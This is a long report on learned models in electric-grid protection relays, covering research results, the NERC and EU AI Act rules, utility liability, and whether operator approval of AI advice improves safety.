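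On a transmission line, an uncleared fault is usually worse than an unnecessary outage, so a general veto is hard to justify, but a narrow one is more promising. Porawagamage and colleagues suggest adding a model on top of a simpler protection principle and confining it to a bounded region of quantities that engineers understand, such as a range of impedance. On the earlier 230-kilovolt line, the model might be allowed to block a Zone 3 trip only when the measured impedance is between 40 and 60 ohms, where heavy load can resemble a distant fault, as it did in 2003. Below 40 ohms, the relay would trip whatever the model's output, so an error could disable only the outer part of the slowest backup zone.

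A time limit on the veto is less useful here. If a block expired after two seconds, a line with a sustained overload would trip two seconds later than before, which is too little time for operators to help. Relays can already use fixed rules to exclude typical load from their tripping zones, so a learned veto would have to do better than those rules.

For fallen wires, it is better on balance to let an AI model trip the line as well as the conventional relay. The relay would miss most of these faults, so a model that caught even half of them would be a large improvement. The utility would have to decide how many extra outages that is worth, and the answer may differ between a dry August and a wet January.

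Another possible safeguard is to let the model act only when its own confidence score is high. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes an algorithm trained on data from the eastern North American grid that had a confidence score of 85 percent. Experts assessed the data, and their scores predicted some of the algorithm's behaviour that its own confidence scores did not. A model can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, so a limit based on physical measurements is a better safeguard.

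### Models that trip without a relay

The most ambitious Sandia design is a small device that sits beside a conventional relay and can trip the same breaker. The device uses learned classifiers to estimate the grid's layout, the type of fault and whether the fault lies in its own zone. It trips at once for a fault in its main zone and after 0.2 seconds for one in its backup zone. Because it uses only local measurements, it can keep working when communication fails.

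Reno and colleagues ran the fault classifiers on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, connected to a real-time grid simulator. The trip signal arrived about 28 milliseconds after the fault began, so computing power isn't a serious obstacle. In separate simulations, the classifiers identified every type of fault correctly. But the researchers simulated faults at every 5 percent of each line section and randomly chose which to use for training, so most test faults were close to a training fault. The test set for fault types contained only faults, so the results don't show how often the classifiers would cause a trip when there is no fault.

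A second Sandia detector, which learned to recognize normal operation and flag departures from it, performed unevenly across the ten relay locations. It missed fewer than 0.2 percent of faults at most locations but 17.7 percent at one. Its performance also declined after about 60,000 samples beyond the end of its training data, or three and a half days at the simulation's sampling rate. The researchers attribute the decline to seasonal changes.

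The team also trained five kinds of classifier on simulations, then tested them on real faults that they staged on a small direct-current grid at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Three identified the type of fault with at least 99 percent accuracy. A decision tree scored 80 percent at one measuring point and 49 percent at another. So classifiers trained on simulations can work in the field, but their accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. The Kirtland grid runs at 750 volts and serves a handful of buildings, so these results are weak evidence for transmission lines.

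Reno and Blakely argue for AI-based relays, but only if the AI is guaranteed to move the grid towards a more stable state in an event unlike any in its training data. It need not find the best action. The tests at Sandia measure accuracy on chosen faults and do not establish this guarantee.

PNNL (2023) describes a neural network that detects faults from local measurements and runs on a small computer of the kind hobbyists use for image recognition. Other PNNL researchers have trained programs to decide when to disconnect customers or brake a generator after a disturbance. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns from a score. That work concerns emergency control, which keeps the grid stable once the relays have cleared a fault. The program has longer to act than a relay does, and fixed limits can cap how much load it may disconnect. Its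 results come from simulated grids. In PNNL's survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) caution that machine learning may not solve every problem in power systems.

### What commercial relays contain

INL states that many vendors have begun to use AI to assist with fault detection, and that modern digital relays already perform much of the same work. It doesn't name the products or say which ones contain learned models. A product described as "intelligent" or "adaptive" doesn't necessarily contain one, since a relay that switches between stored settings by a fixed rule is also adaptive.

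The best-documented case is the product mentioned earlier that checks whether an arc has gone out before a line recloses. PSRC's example shows that a useful network can be small, with only nine artificial neurons in three layers. The published evidence is limited, however. PSRC presents three recordings in which the network responded correctly, although its output became less steady when one arc reignited, and gives no error rate over a larger set. The product also uses conventional criteria, which limit the harm if the network errs.

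INL expects AI for fault detection to remain mainly a passive aid for the first few years, while conventional protection continues to handle severe faults independently. Buyers would benefit from asking which model outputs can reach the trip circuit and what other confirmation is required before the breaker opens.

### Could better fixed methods do the same job?

Many of the problems with inverters come from relying on the size of the current, but engineers can measure other quantities. Line differential protection uses the difference between the currents at the two ends of a line. In the district example, 350 amperes flow into a healthy line and 350 flow out, so the difference is close to zero. If the inverters feed 420 amperes into a fault on the line and nothing leaves at the far end, the difference is 420 amperes. An engineer could set the threshold at 60 amperes, far below normal load,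 and the relay would respond quickly to a fault that an overcurrent relay might take 14 seconds to clear.

Differential protection needs a communication link, which is common on important transmission lines but expensive on distribution lines with dozens of branches. It also wouldn't detect the 7.5-ampere fault from the fallen wire.

Other schemes use a link more simply. If one end of a line has a strong source and the other has only inverters, the relay at the strong end can detect a fault and send a signal that opens the breaker at the weak end. The weak end then doesn't have to detect the fault from its own small current. All these schemes are vulnerable because they depend on the link, which is why Sandia wanted a local backup.

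Reno and colleagues also developed a method that locates faults from the physics of the line, without training or a large fault current. For a simple line, it rests on this equation:

v = R × i + L × (di/dt)

Here v is the voltage at the relay, i is the current, and di/dt is how fast the current is changing. R and L are the resistance and inductance between the relay and the fault. Suppose the relay measures 150 volts when the current is 100 amperes and rising by 50,000 amperes per second. A moment later, it measures 140 volts when the current is 200 amperes and rising by 20,000 amperes per second. Solving the two resulting equations gives R = 0.5 ohms and L = 2 millihenries. If the line has 1 millihenry per kilometre, the fault is 2 kilometres away.

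The calculation works for any power source because the equation describes only the line. Resistance in the fault itself mainly increases R, so L still indicates the distance to the fault if only one source feeds it. Measurement noise can be a problem because the method depends on how fast the current changes over very short intervals.

Travelling-wave protection is faster still. A fault sends a sharp electrical wave along the line at almost the speed of light, and the times it reaches each end show where it started. The size of the wave depends little on conditions before the fault. The wave takes about a third of a millisecond to cross a 100-kilometre line. On a short distribution line, the first wave and its reflections arrive within millionths of a second of each other, and the later ones may be too weak to use. Conventional versions of the method therefore need either a communication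 link or a longer line. The Sandia team tried to avoid this requirement by having a learned classifier examine the wave's energy at different frequencies, so fixed and learned methods can be combined.

Grid authorities can also change how inverters respond to faults. IEEE 2800, a standard for plants connected to the transmission grid, requires an inverter to supply unbalanced current during an unbalanced fault. The current must be proportional to the voltage imbalance and keep a set angle to it. This predictable pattern would restore some of the information that relays used to get from spinning generators.

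Slane and Mate point out that American grid companies need not follow the standard unless an authority with jurisdiction over them adopts it. The standard also lets grid companies and plant owners agree on different behaviour in some situations, which would bring back part of the variety that makes settings difficult. It also can't make an inverter deliver five times its rated current. Even if every plant followed the standard exactly, grid companies would still have to replace or supplement relays that depend on a large current wherever inverters are the only source.

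## What do laws and mandatory standards allow?

Neither North America's mandatory grid standards nor the European Union's AI Act bans a learned model from tripping a breaker. Both impose duties on whoever builds or runs such a model, and those duties become much heavier if the model changes often. The North American standards also require more proof that an update is safe from attackers than that the updated relay will trip for the right faults.

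### No ban in the North American standards

In the United States, NERC's standards become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In a June 2026 filing, FERC describes the cybersecurity standards as results-based, meaning they do not specify a technology and each company decides how best to comply. A commentary on Energy Central, a website for utility professionals, says that almost all of these standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. It adds that utilities still can't use AI wherever they like, because they must address any new risk it brings to systems that monitor or control the grid.

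The standards for protection are equally neutral, setting out what a relay's owner must do whatever logic the relay runs. In its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, NERC wrote that AI could make protection settings adaptive, so that people would not have to change them. The comments were mainly about AI's benefits, and they propose changing settings, which is a smaller step than letting a model decide when to trip.

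NERC's protection engineers have only begun to discuss AI in protection systems. According to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026), a small group in NERC's protection working group is writing a short paper called "Use of AI in Protection Systems". The group has discussed two modest examples, an EPRI tool that reads substation diagrams and AI that develops relay settings. The paper will not be binding, though it could influence what auditors and engineers regard as good practice.

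NERC's standards apply to the bulk grid, generally 100 kilovolts and above, and federal law excludes local distribution from its authority. The most promising use of AI in protection, a model that trips a 13-kilovolt line when a wire falls on dry ground, would therefore mostly be a matter for state regulators.

### Seven standards that affect a learned relay

| Standard | Main duty | Difficulty with a learned model |
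|---|---|---|
| PRC-004-6 | Find and correct the causes of misoperations | The cause may be hard to find |
| PRC-005-6 | Check relays at fixed intervals | The model may change many times between checks |
| PRC-027-1 | Develop settings so that relays trip in the intended order | No formula gives the model's trip time |
| PRC-012-2 | Have remedial action schemes reviewed before use | Retraining may require a new review |
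| CIP-010-4 | Authorise and record changes to software | Frequent updates mean frequent paperwork |
| CIP-013-2 | Manage the risks of buying from vendors | The vendor may control the training and the updates |
| PER-003-2 | Staff control rooms with certified operators | Almost none, because no operator approves a trip |

The last standard, PER-003, requires companies to fill the control room positions that run the grid in real time with people who hold a NERC certificate. Software can't hold one, so a utility couldn't replace its system operators with an AI agent. The standard doesn't ban AI from grid protection, though it is the one most likely to be read that way. It covers only those control room positions, and relays have always tripped without an operator's consent.

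### Does the law require an explanation for every wrong trip?

NERC's *PRC-004-6* gives the owner of a breaker 120 days after the breaker opens to identify whether its protection system misoperated. Once the owner finds a cause, it has 60 days to develop a corrective action plan or explain why it won't, according to a summary of the rule in *NSRF*, a presentation for Texas companies (Giffin, 2024). The plan must also address whether the owner's other protection systems have the same problem.

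An earlier version of the rule, NERC's *Standard PRC-004-5(i)*, lists evidence that an owner can use to show it carried out the review, including the sequence of events, disturbance recordings, test results and relay targets. A relay target indicates which element caused the trip. If a single neural network makes the trip decision, the target can only show that the neural network caused the trip.

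An owner that can't find the cause of a wrong trip must take some investigative step at least once every two full calendar quarters until it finds the cause or declares that it found none. An unexplained trip is therefore lawful if the owner has honestly investigated it, so the duty to explain does not by itself bar learned models. But a utility that regularly declared that it found no cause would have no basis for preventing the next wrong trip.

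A smaller issue is that a mistake in a remote update could count against a utility's record when the same mistake made on site would not. Texas RE notes that a trip caused by personnel during on-site maintenance, testing or commissioning does not count as a misoperation. That wording does not seem to cover a trip caused by a model update that a vendor sends from its office.

### Maintenance and coordination

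PRC-005 requires the maintenance checks described earlier at least every six years for an ordinary digital relay, and at least every 12 years for one that monitors its own condition and raises an alarm. A model retrained every month would go through 72 versions between six-year checks and 144 between 12-year checks. A technician could confirm that the installed file matches the approved one. That would probably satisfy the standard, but it would not test how the model responds to a fault.

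No stricter version of PRC-005 is close to adoption. Ndusorouwa reports that the first draft of PRC-005-7 received only 35 percent support in its ballot and that the project has not advanced since. That draft concerned other equipment, such as protective functions in generator controls. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in the middle of North America, lists a guide to version 6 dated May 2026.

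Coordination will probably cause more work. NERC's *PRC-027-1* requires a process for developing new and revised settings. The process must include updating the short-circuit model, reviewing the settings and, where two companies' equipment meets, exchanging proposed settings with the neighbour. The neighbour must report any problems or confirm that there are none, and the companies must address any problems before the settings go into service. Omitting a required part of the process is a violation. Every six years, owners must either repeat the coordination study or check whether fault currents have changed by 15 percent or more, which would trigger a new study.

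The standard was written for settings and does not define how to exchange a neural network. Without a formula for the trip time, the neighbour would need simulated results, a guaranteed maximum, or a copy of the model, which the vendor might refuse to share.

Remedial action schemes face the strictest approval process. The reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, must review any new or functionally modified scheme before a company puts it into service. PRC-012 gives the coordinator four full months to do this. A change of logic counts as a functional modification unless it only corrects an existing error. If a scheme's model changed every month, three or four newer versions could be waiting by the time the coordinator finished reviewing the first. PRC-012 doesn't ban AI from these schemes, but it makes frequent retraining close to impossible.

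### The cybersecurity rules that FERC approved in March 2026

CIP-010 and CIP-013 are two of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. FERC (2026) approved new versions of both, along with nine others, in Order No. 919, mainly to let companies use virtualization, in which several simulated computers share one physical machine.

The current CIP-010 relies on a baseline, a record of the firmware, other software, network ports and security patches on a device. When a company changes any of these, it must authorise the change, check that it has not weakened the security controls, and update the record within 30 days. The new version also lets companies manage change without a fixed baseline, because virtual systems can move between servers. That could suit AI models that are updated often, although FERC did not approve it for that reason.

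Under the implementation plan, compliance becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028, the first day of the first calendar quarter that starts at least 24 months after 26 May 2026. Companies may adopt the new versions earlier, on one of three dates, the first of which was in late November 2026. FERC estimates that about 400 companies will each spend 577 hours and $49,045 on the extra paperwork over three years. These costs come from the rules whether or not a company uses AI.

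The order will also let companies invoke an exception themselves, rather than apply for one, when a device cannot meet a security requirement. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for utilities, said protective relays will increasingly need this exception. FERC feared it would lose sight of how companies used exceptions, so it ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require reports from companies and file an annual summary. NERC's example of a device that might qualify is a firmware-based "black box", meaning a device with few configuration options. The exception would not excuse a utility from investigating an AI model whose reasoning nobody understands.

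Companies have lighter duties for smaller substations. In Order No. 918, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which requires companies to authenticate remote users of "low-impact" systems, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious communications. These requirements cover part of the risk from a vendor's update channel. Two commenters objected that the standard requires companies to detect malicious communications but not to respond to them. FERC approved it unchanged, noting that companies must already have incident response plans.

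### NERC's plans for 2026

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) assesses whether the standards keep up with new threats. It finds that most of the operational technology on the bulk grid now falls outside the stricter rules for medium- and high-impact systems. Its main recommendations are stronger login checks for remote access, protection of data sent over public telecommunications networks, and faster work on rules for cloud services.

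None of the planned standards is specific to AI. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, cites an industry survey that ranked attacks on AI tools 18th of 21 risks. That ranking does not measure how worried companies are that a model will make a mistake without being attacked.

The cloud project could still matter a great deal for learned relays, because a vendor would probably retrain its models on rented cloud servers. NERC has raised the project from medium to high priority, and its drafting team was taking informal comments until August 2026. Until new rules exist, a utility that sends fault records to a vendor's cloud and accepts a model in return has to make that arrangement comply with standards written mainly for equipment on its own premises.

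### A relay model retrained every month

Suppose a utility installs a learned model in a relay on a 230-kilovolt line, next to a conventional relay, and the vendor retrains the model every month on new fault records. The substation connects to five others, each by one 230-kilovolt line. Under NERC's criteria each line counts for 700 points, for a total of 3,500. That exceeds the threshold of 3,000, so the relay is part of a medium-impact system and CIP-010 and CIP-013 apply. With four lines the total would be 2,800, and the relay would generally come under the lighter rules.

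CIP-013 requires the utility to have a plan for the vendor's risks before it buys the relay. The plan must cover how the vendor discloses security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the utility verifies software, and how both sides control remote access. The standard does not require the vendor to reveal its training data, but a careful utility would write that disclosure into the contract, along with the right to keep every version.

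When a new version arrives, staff confirm that it comes from the vendor and that nobody has altered it. An authorised person then approves the change. Staff check its effect on the security controls and update the baseline within 30 days, by which time the next version is due.

But this assumes the new model counts as a software change. It clearly does if the vendor delivers it as firmware. If it arrives as a separate file of numbers, the utility might argue the file is more like relay settings, which the baseline does not list. The risk is the same either way, so the utility would do better to treat every new model as a software change.

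The utility must also decide whether the new model counts as a revised setting under PRC-027. It is sensible to treat it as one if it can change when the relay trips. Twelve times a year, engineers would then review the new model and send the neighbour enough information to check coordination. The utility and its neighbour could reduce this work by agreeing on fixed limits within which any version must trip, and having conventional logic enforce them.

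| Task | What the standards require | What they leave to the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The update's effect on security controls, and periodic checks of the relay | Whether the new model trips for the right faults |
| Record | Authorised changes, the software baseline, and evidence of settings reviews | Training data, test results and old versions of the model |
| Approve | The software change and, if settings change, the coordination with neighbours | The lowest acceptable accuracy |
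| Explain | Whether a trip was a misoperation, and its cause if the owner can find it | Why the model's internal numbers produced that answer |

The most serious gap, shown in the first row, is that no NERC standard requires the utility to run simulated faults through each new version before that version can trip a live line. This matters less for a conventional relay, because its logic stays the same and engineers review any change in its settings. For a model that changes every month, running simulated faults is the most important test, and it would be voluntary.

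Suppose the relay trips wrongly on 1 March. The utility has until 29 June to determine whether this was a misoperation. By then the vendor has issued four newer versions, so engineers can investigate only if someone kept the March version and the waveforms. If they find a cause on the last day, they have another 60 days to develop the corrective plan. The correction might be to retrain the model, but the utility should be able to show that the new version handles the March event properly, and should check every other relay that runs the same model.

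The paperwork grows with the number of relays. If 200 relays each received 12 updates a year, and each update took two hours of staff time, the work would take 4,800 hours a year and cost $408,000 at the $85 an hour that FERC uses in its estimates. Retraining once a year would cut the cost to $34,000. The utility could also save time by approving one model for all 200 relays, but then a single flaw could make all of them trip together.

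### The EU's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates AI by its use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. Under Article 6, a system on that list is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment.

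The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or that endangers people or property if it fails. Recital 55, which helps to interpret the law, narrows this for infrastructure to systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function. The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

| System | Is it a safety component? | Probable result |
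|---|---|---|
| Conventional relay | Yes, but it runs rules written by people | Outside the Act, because it is not an AI system |
| Learned model that trips a breaker | Yes, it directly protects equipment and people | High-risk |
| Load forecast that staff use for scheduling | Usually no, its effect on safety is indirect | Not high-risk |
| Learned monitor that warns of network intrusions | No, if it serves only cybersecurity | Not high-risk |

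The trip function is the clearest case, though the recital leaves some room for argument. A line can carry current without a relay, so protection is not strictly necessary for the line to work. A manufacturer might still claim that the relay is necessary, and so falls outside the recital, because no grid company would run a high-voltage line without protection. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, since it would exempt the most dangerous components for being indispensable.

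The other two answers depend on what the software can do. If the load-forecasting software automatically disconnected customers whenever it predicted a shortage, its role would be much closer to protection. If the cybersecurity monitor could open a breaker or disable a relay it flagged as taken over by an attacker, it would no longer serve cybersecurity alone, and the exemption would be doubtful.

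### What the EU duties would mean for a relay

The manufacturer, or "provider", of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and cybersecure. For electricity supply, the provider can assess for itself whether the system meets the requirements. The grid company that uses the system, called the "deployer", must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents, with a shorter deadline for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

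Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect problems, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. The Act does not require a person to approve each trip, which would rule out any learned relay because a fault leaves about a tenth of a second to act. It does require two people to verify certain biometric identifications. It also calls for oversight that fits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

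For a relay, oversight could mean that engineers monitor the model's decisions, compare them with a conventional relay's, and can disable the model without leaving the line unprotected. People already control protection in much the same way. A stop button that switched off the only relay on a line would be a poor way to comply with Article 14, so in practice the article is a strong reason to keep a conventional relay beside the model.

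Monthly retraining is easier to reconcile with the AI Act than with PRC-012 if the manufacturer plans for it. The Act requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification. When a system keeps learning in service, changes do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A manufacturer could specify the kind of data, the tests and the limits for each update from the start. A grid company that retrained the model in an unplanned way that affected its compliance could become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

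Under the Act as adopted, the Annex III duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. The later date applies only if the amendment is in force, and a manufacturer should confirm this before relying on it. Systems on the market before the duties apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives manufacturers some reason to sell early and then change little.

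### New York asks what utilities are running

Regulators can't enforce rules on AI systems they don't know about. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utilities must explain how they use AI and what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, or by about 16 November. The inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

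The regulators cited concerns including privacy and the risk that a model will make things up. Dennis DiBari, of the state's Department of Public Service, called AI in critical infrastructure a new kind of threat. The uses under discussion were inspection, outage management and customer service. As reported, the decision does not single out protection or forbid any use.

Asking about the type of model is useful, but for protection it would also help to know whether the model can open a breaker, who can update it, and what takes over if it fails. A utility could comply fully with the reporting duty and still mention "AI-assisted fault detection" without saying whether the software only sends an alert or can also open a breaker.

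Penalties help enforce the duty. Under existing New York law, as quoted in a bill in the State Legislature, a utility that knowingly disobeys the commission's orders faces a penalty of up to $100,000 for each offence, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A utility that deliberately filed a month late could in theory owe $3 million. The bill would replace the fixed ceiling with a sum that the commission sets after weighing several factors.

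### Who pays when a learned relay errs?

The utility is still responsible to NERC for its protection system, no matter who wrote the model. After the 2008 Florida blackout, in which an engineer had disabled two levels of protection, Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million penalty. The legal maximum is now more than $1.5 million per violation per day, although most penalties are far smaller. The utility breaks the rules if it fails to review a wrong trip, follow its own process or keep the required records, but the wrong trip is not in itself a violation.

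Customers often can't recover their losses from an outage. In many American states, service terms approved by the regulator protect a utility from claims over ordinary negligence, so customers have to prove gross negligence. In 1984, New York's highest court upheld a finding of gross negligence against Consolidated Edison over the 1977 blackout. A year later, it rejected a claim by a tenant who fell on an unlit staircase during the same blackout, because the landlord, not the tenant, was the company's customer for the staircase lighting.

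Using a learned relay could affect whether a court finds the utility grossly negligent. Gross negligence would be hard to prove if the utility had tested the model on recorded faults and kept a conventional relay in service. Proving it would be much easier if the utility had removed the conventional relay on a vendor's assurance and ignored earlier false trips. The utility might then try to recover its costs from the vendor, but contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, sometimes at the price of the product, which is tiny compared with the cost of a regional blackout.

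The EU is making it easier for individuals to sue manufacturers. Its new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help a homeowner whose house burned down after a learned relay failed to trip. The grid company could not use the directive to recover its losses, because only natural persons can claim.

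### Why a regulated utility may be too cautious

Suppose a learned detector would save customers $1 million a year by preventing outages and cost $200,000 a year to run. Each year, it would also have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout that does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so society would gain $700,000 a year on average.

A sensible utility manager would turn the detector down even though customers would be better off with it. The regulator would probably let the utility charge customers the $200,000 running cost, and the $1 million benefit would go to customers too, so the utility would neither gain nor lose from either. But if the blackout led to a $25 million penalty that the utility couldn't pass on, its expected loss would be $25,000 a year, before counting lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

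Reviews of past spending add to this bias. State regulators can refuse to let a utility recover imprudent costs, and they judge prudence partly by what other utilities were doing at the time. If a bad setting makes a conventional relay trip wrongly, the mistake and the equipment are both familiar, but the first utility to put a learned model in a trip circuit has no industry practice to point to. Utilities also typically earn a return on equipment but not on subscriptions, so a new communication link for differential protection may be more attractive to shareholders than a model that a vendor retrains for an annual fee.

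The law can also give utilities reasons to change their protection systems. Some states reward utilities for fewer or shorter outages, so the company shares in the benefit. In California, courts have held utilities liable for property damage from fires that their equipment starts, even when the utility was not negligent. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 facing wildfire claims that it estimated at about $30 billion. For a company in that position, a detector that finds fallen wires could be worth using even if it caused many false trips, and keeping the old relay also carries legal and financial risk.

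## Does human approval of AI advice make the grid safer?

A relay trips too fast for a person to approve it, but many control room decisions take minutes or hours. For those decisions, the usual safeguard is that AI recommends an action and a system operator approves or rejects it. This can make the grid safer if operators check the advice and notice when it is wrong, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The two most relevant studies had nine participants in total, and neither was designed to test whether an operator would catch a plausible mistake.

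Decisions that must be made within seconds are a borderline case. An operator can press a button in ten seconds, but that isn't enough time to compare a recommendation with the state of the grid, so her approval adds very little safety.

### How checking turns into habit

NERC's November 2024 paper on AI in system operations describes how an operator can go from checking every recommendation to pressing "Proceed" by habit. This can happen without any step looking careless. Suppose a new tool makes 20 recommendations per shift for relieving overloaded lines. At first the operator checks each one by opening the network diagram and running her own simulation, which takes three minutes per recommendation, or an hour per shift. If one recommendation in 1,000 is seriously wrong, she will spend an average of 50 hours on these checks for every serious error she could find.

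After a month without finding a mistake, the operator checks only the recommendations that look odd. Later, when the phones are ringing, she presses "Proceed" before reading the details. The grid stays within its limits, which seems to confirm her trust in the tool.

The number of bad actions that reach the grid depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often the operator misses it. The figures below are invented, but they show how the two can move in opposite directions:

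| Tool and operator | Bad recommendations per 1,000 | Share the operator catches | Bad actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tool, careful operator | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Improved tool, careful operator | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Improved tool, approval by habit | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |

The improved tool makes a fifth as many mistakes, but more of them get past the operator once the operator stops checking its advice. A utility that tracked only the tool's accuracy would think safety had improved.

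### Automation bias

Habit is one cause of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, this bias has led people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag.

Even without AI, grid operators can mistake a lack of alarms for a sign that nothing is wrong. FirstEnergy's operators did this when their alarm system failed before the 2003 blackout. Requiring human approval would not help in such a case, because operators would have no recommendation to reject.

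It is less clear how strongly automation bias affects experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. The studies among the nine that had a similar design found much weaker evidence of bias.

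This is encouraging, since system operators are experts with a great deal at stake. But a short experiment can't show what happens after thousands of correct recommendations, when habit would set in.

### Losing track of the grid, and losing the skill to run it

An operator who works out her own solution learns, for example, which lines are nearly full and which power plants can still increase their output. If she accepts a finished plan from an AI tool, she doesn't learn these things. She may notice only when the tool fails and she has to take over in the middle of a problem.

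Operators gradually lose manual skills they don't practice. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) points out that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career, yet must stay competent at them. AI could make more tasks this rare. If a tool handled nearly all overloaded lines, operators would relieve one by hand only in rare emergencies instead of every day.

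Automation can also reduce human error. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that repetitive tasks bore people and give them too little to think about, which makes mistakes more likely. They consider such tasks good candidates for at least partial automation. By the same reasoning, approving a long series of nearly identical recommendations is a poor job to give a person.

### What specialists thought in 2024

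NERC's paper also reports a survey of industry specialists. About half of the respondents thought they would know when an AI tool was giving a bad answer, while nearly all said such tools need people to keep them working properly.

The survey had only 47 responses and did not use a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the first figure could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. It also measures confidence, not ability. Still, the two answers fit together awkwardly, because supervision is a weak safeguard if half of the specialists doubt that they would recognise a bad answer. (Keeping a tool working properly may also mean maintaining and retraining it, which doesn't require anyone to spot a bad answer on the spot.)

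*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) drew on the views of 110 experts, but it covered where machine learning could advance, not whether people can spot its mistakes. Newer surveys on the subject are hard to find.

### An operator who preferred the manual

The PNNL experiment found too little trust in the AI's advice rather than too much. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ACAT, an early prototype, in a replica control room. ACAT uses a neural network to help recommend how to keep the grid within its limits if a line or transformer fails. The single participant solved seven scenarios on a simulated grid, with and without the tool, and was free to ignore its advice.

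He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. He was faster in the other three, but he solved one of those from memory. In five scenarios his trust in the tool averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures.

He had good reasons for his distrust. ACAT identified equipment by the numbers in the computer model, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. It also proposed cutting off customers too often. Operators treat that as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without it. Human approval worked here, but the advice was so far from normal practice that an expert could hardly miss the problem.

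Distrust may also have limited how much ACAT helped him. In one scenario he took almost twice as long with ACAT, but his solution changed the grid only about half as much, which means less expense and less equipment switching. He still trusted the tool less than the manual. He had already solved that scenario once without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Another scenario shows that an operator's own judgement can cause a failure. The participant found a plan that solved the problem in the simulator. On the console that stood for the real grid, he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that he didn't need it. The grid ended up outside its limits. Simulating the plan without that step would have shown him the mistake.

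The study tested a prototype with one participant, so it can't show how operators in general would treat a good tool. Its most useful lesson is that explaining how the AI works may not be enough to earn trust. The participant wanted better recommendations, stated in terms he could use.

### Eight operators at TenneT

TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. The operator keeps full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

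Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested an AI-based decision-support tool with all eight senior operators who use it (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*). Each operator worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded equipment and choosing a remedy. Nobody failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. Their trust averaged 69 out of 100. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help in their work.

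Three of the operators then used the tool more freely. They rated it excellent for ease of use and rated the workload as low as the scale allowed. These ratings may be too favorable, because the researchers had chosen two of the three for doing so well in the first part.

The study doesn't settle whether human approval makes the grid safer, because it included no cases in which the AI gave poor advice. The researchers also note that the results might differ under stress or a heavier workload. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing and see exactly which switches to operate, because they already knew. That is efficient for an expert, but an observer would see the same behavior from an operator who accepted the advice out of habit. A test with a wrong switching plan could distinguish expertise from habit.

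The European research project AI4REALNET has prepared for tests of this kind. Its summary on CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists 12 scenarios, 62 performance measures, software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. Results from operators facing those simulated failures would be much better evidence than anything published so far.

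### What an operator can add

The best argument for approval is that operators know things that are missing from the data. A repair crew may be working near a line that the AI recommends loading more heavily, or a breaker may have been slow to close the week before. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) lists protests, accidents and major events such as the Olympics among the things that can disrupt operations. An operator who has just spoken to the police may know about a protest before it appears in any database.

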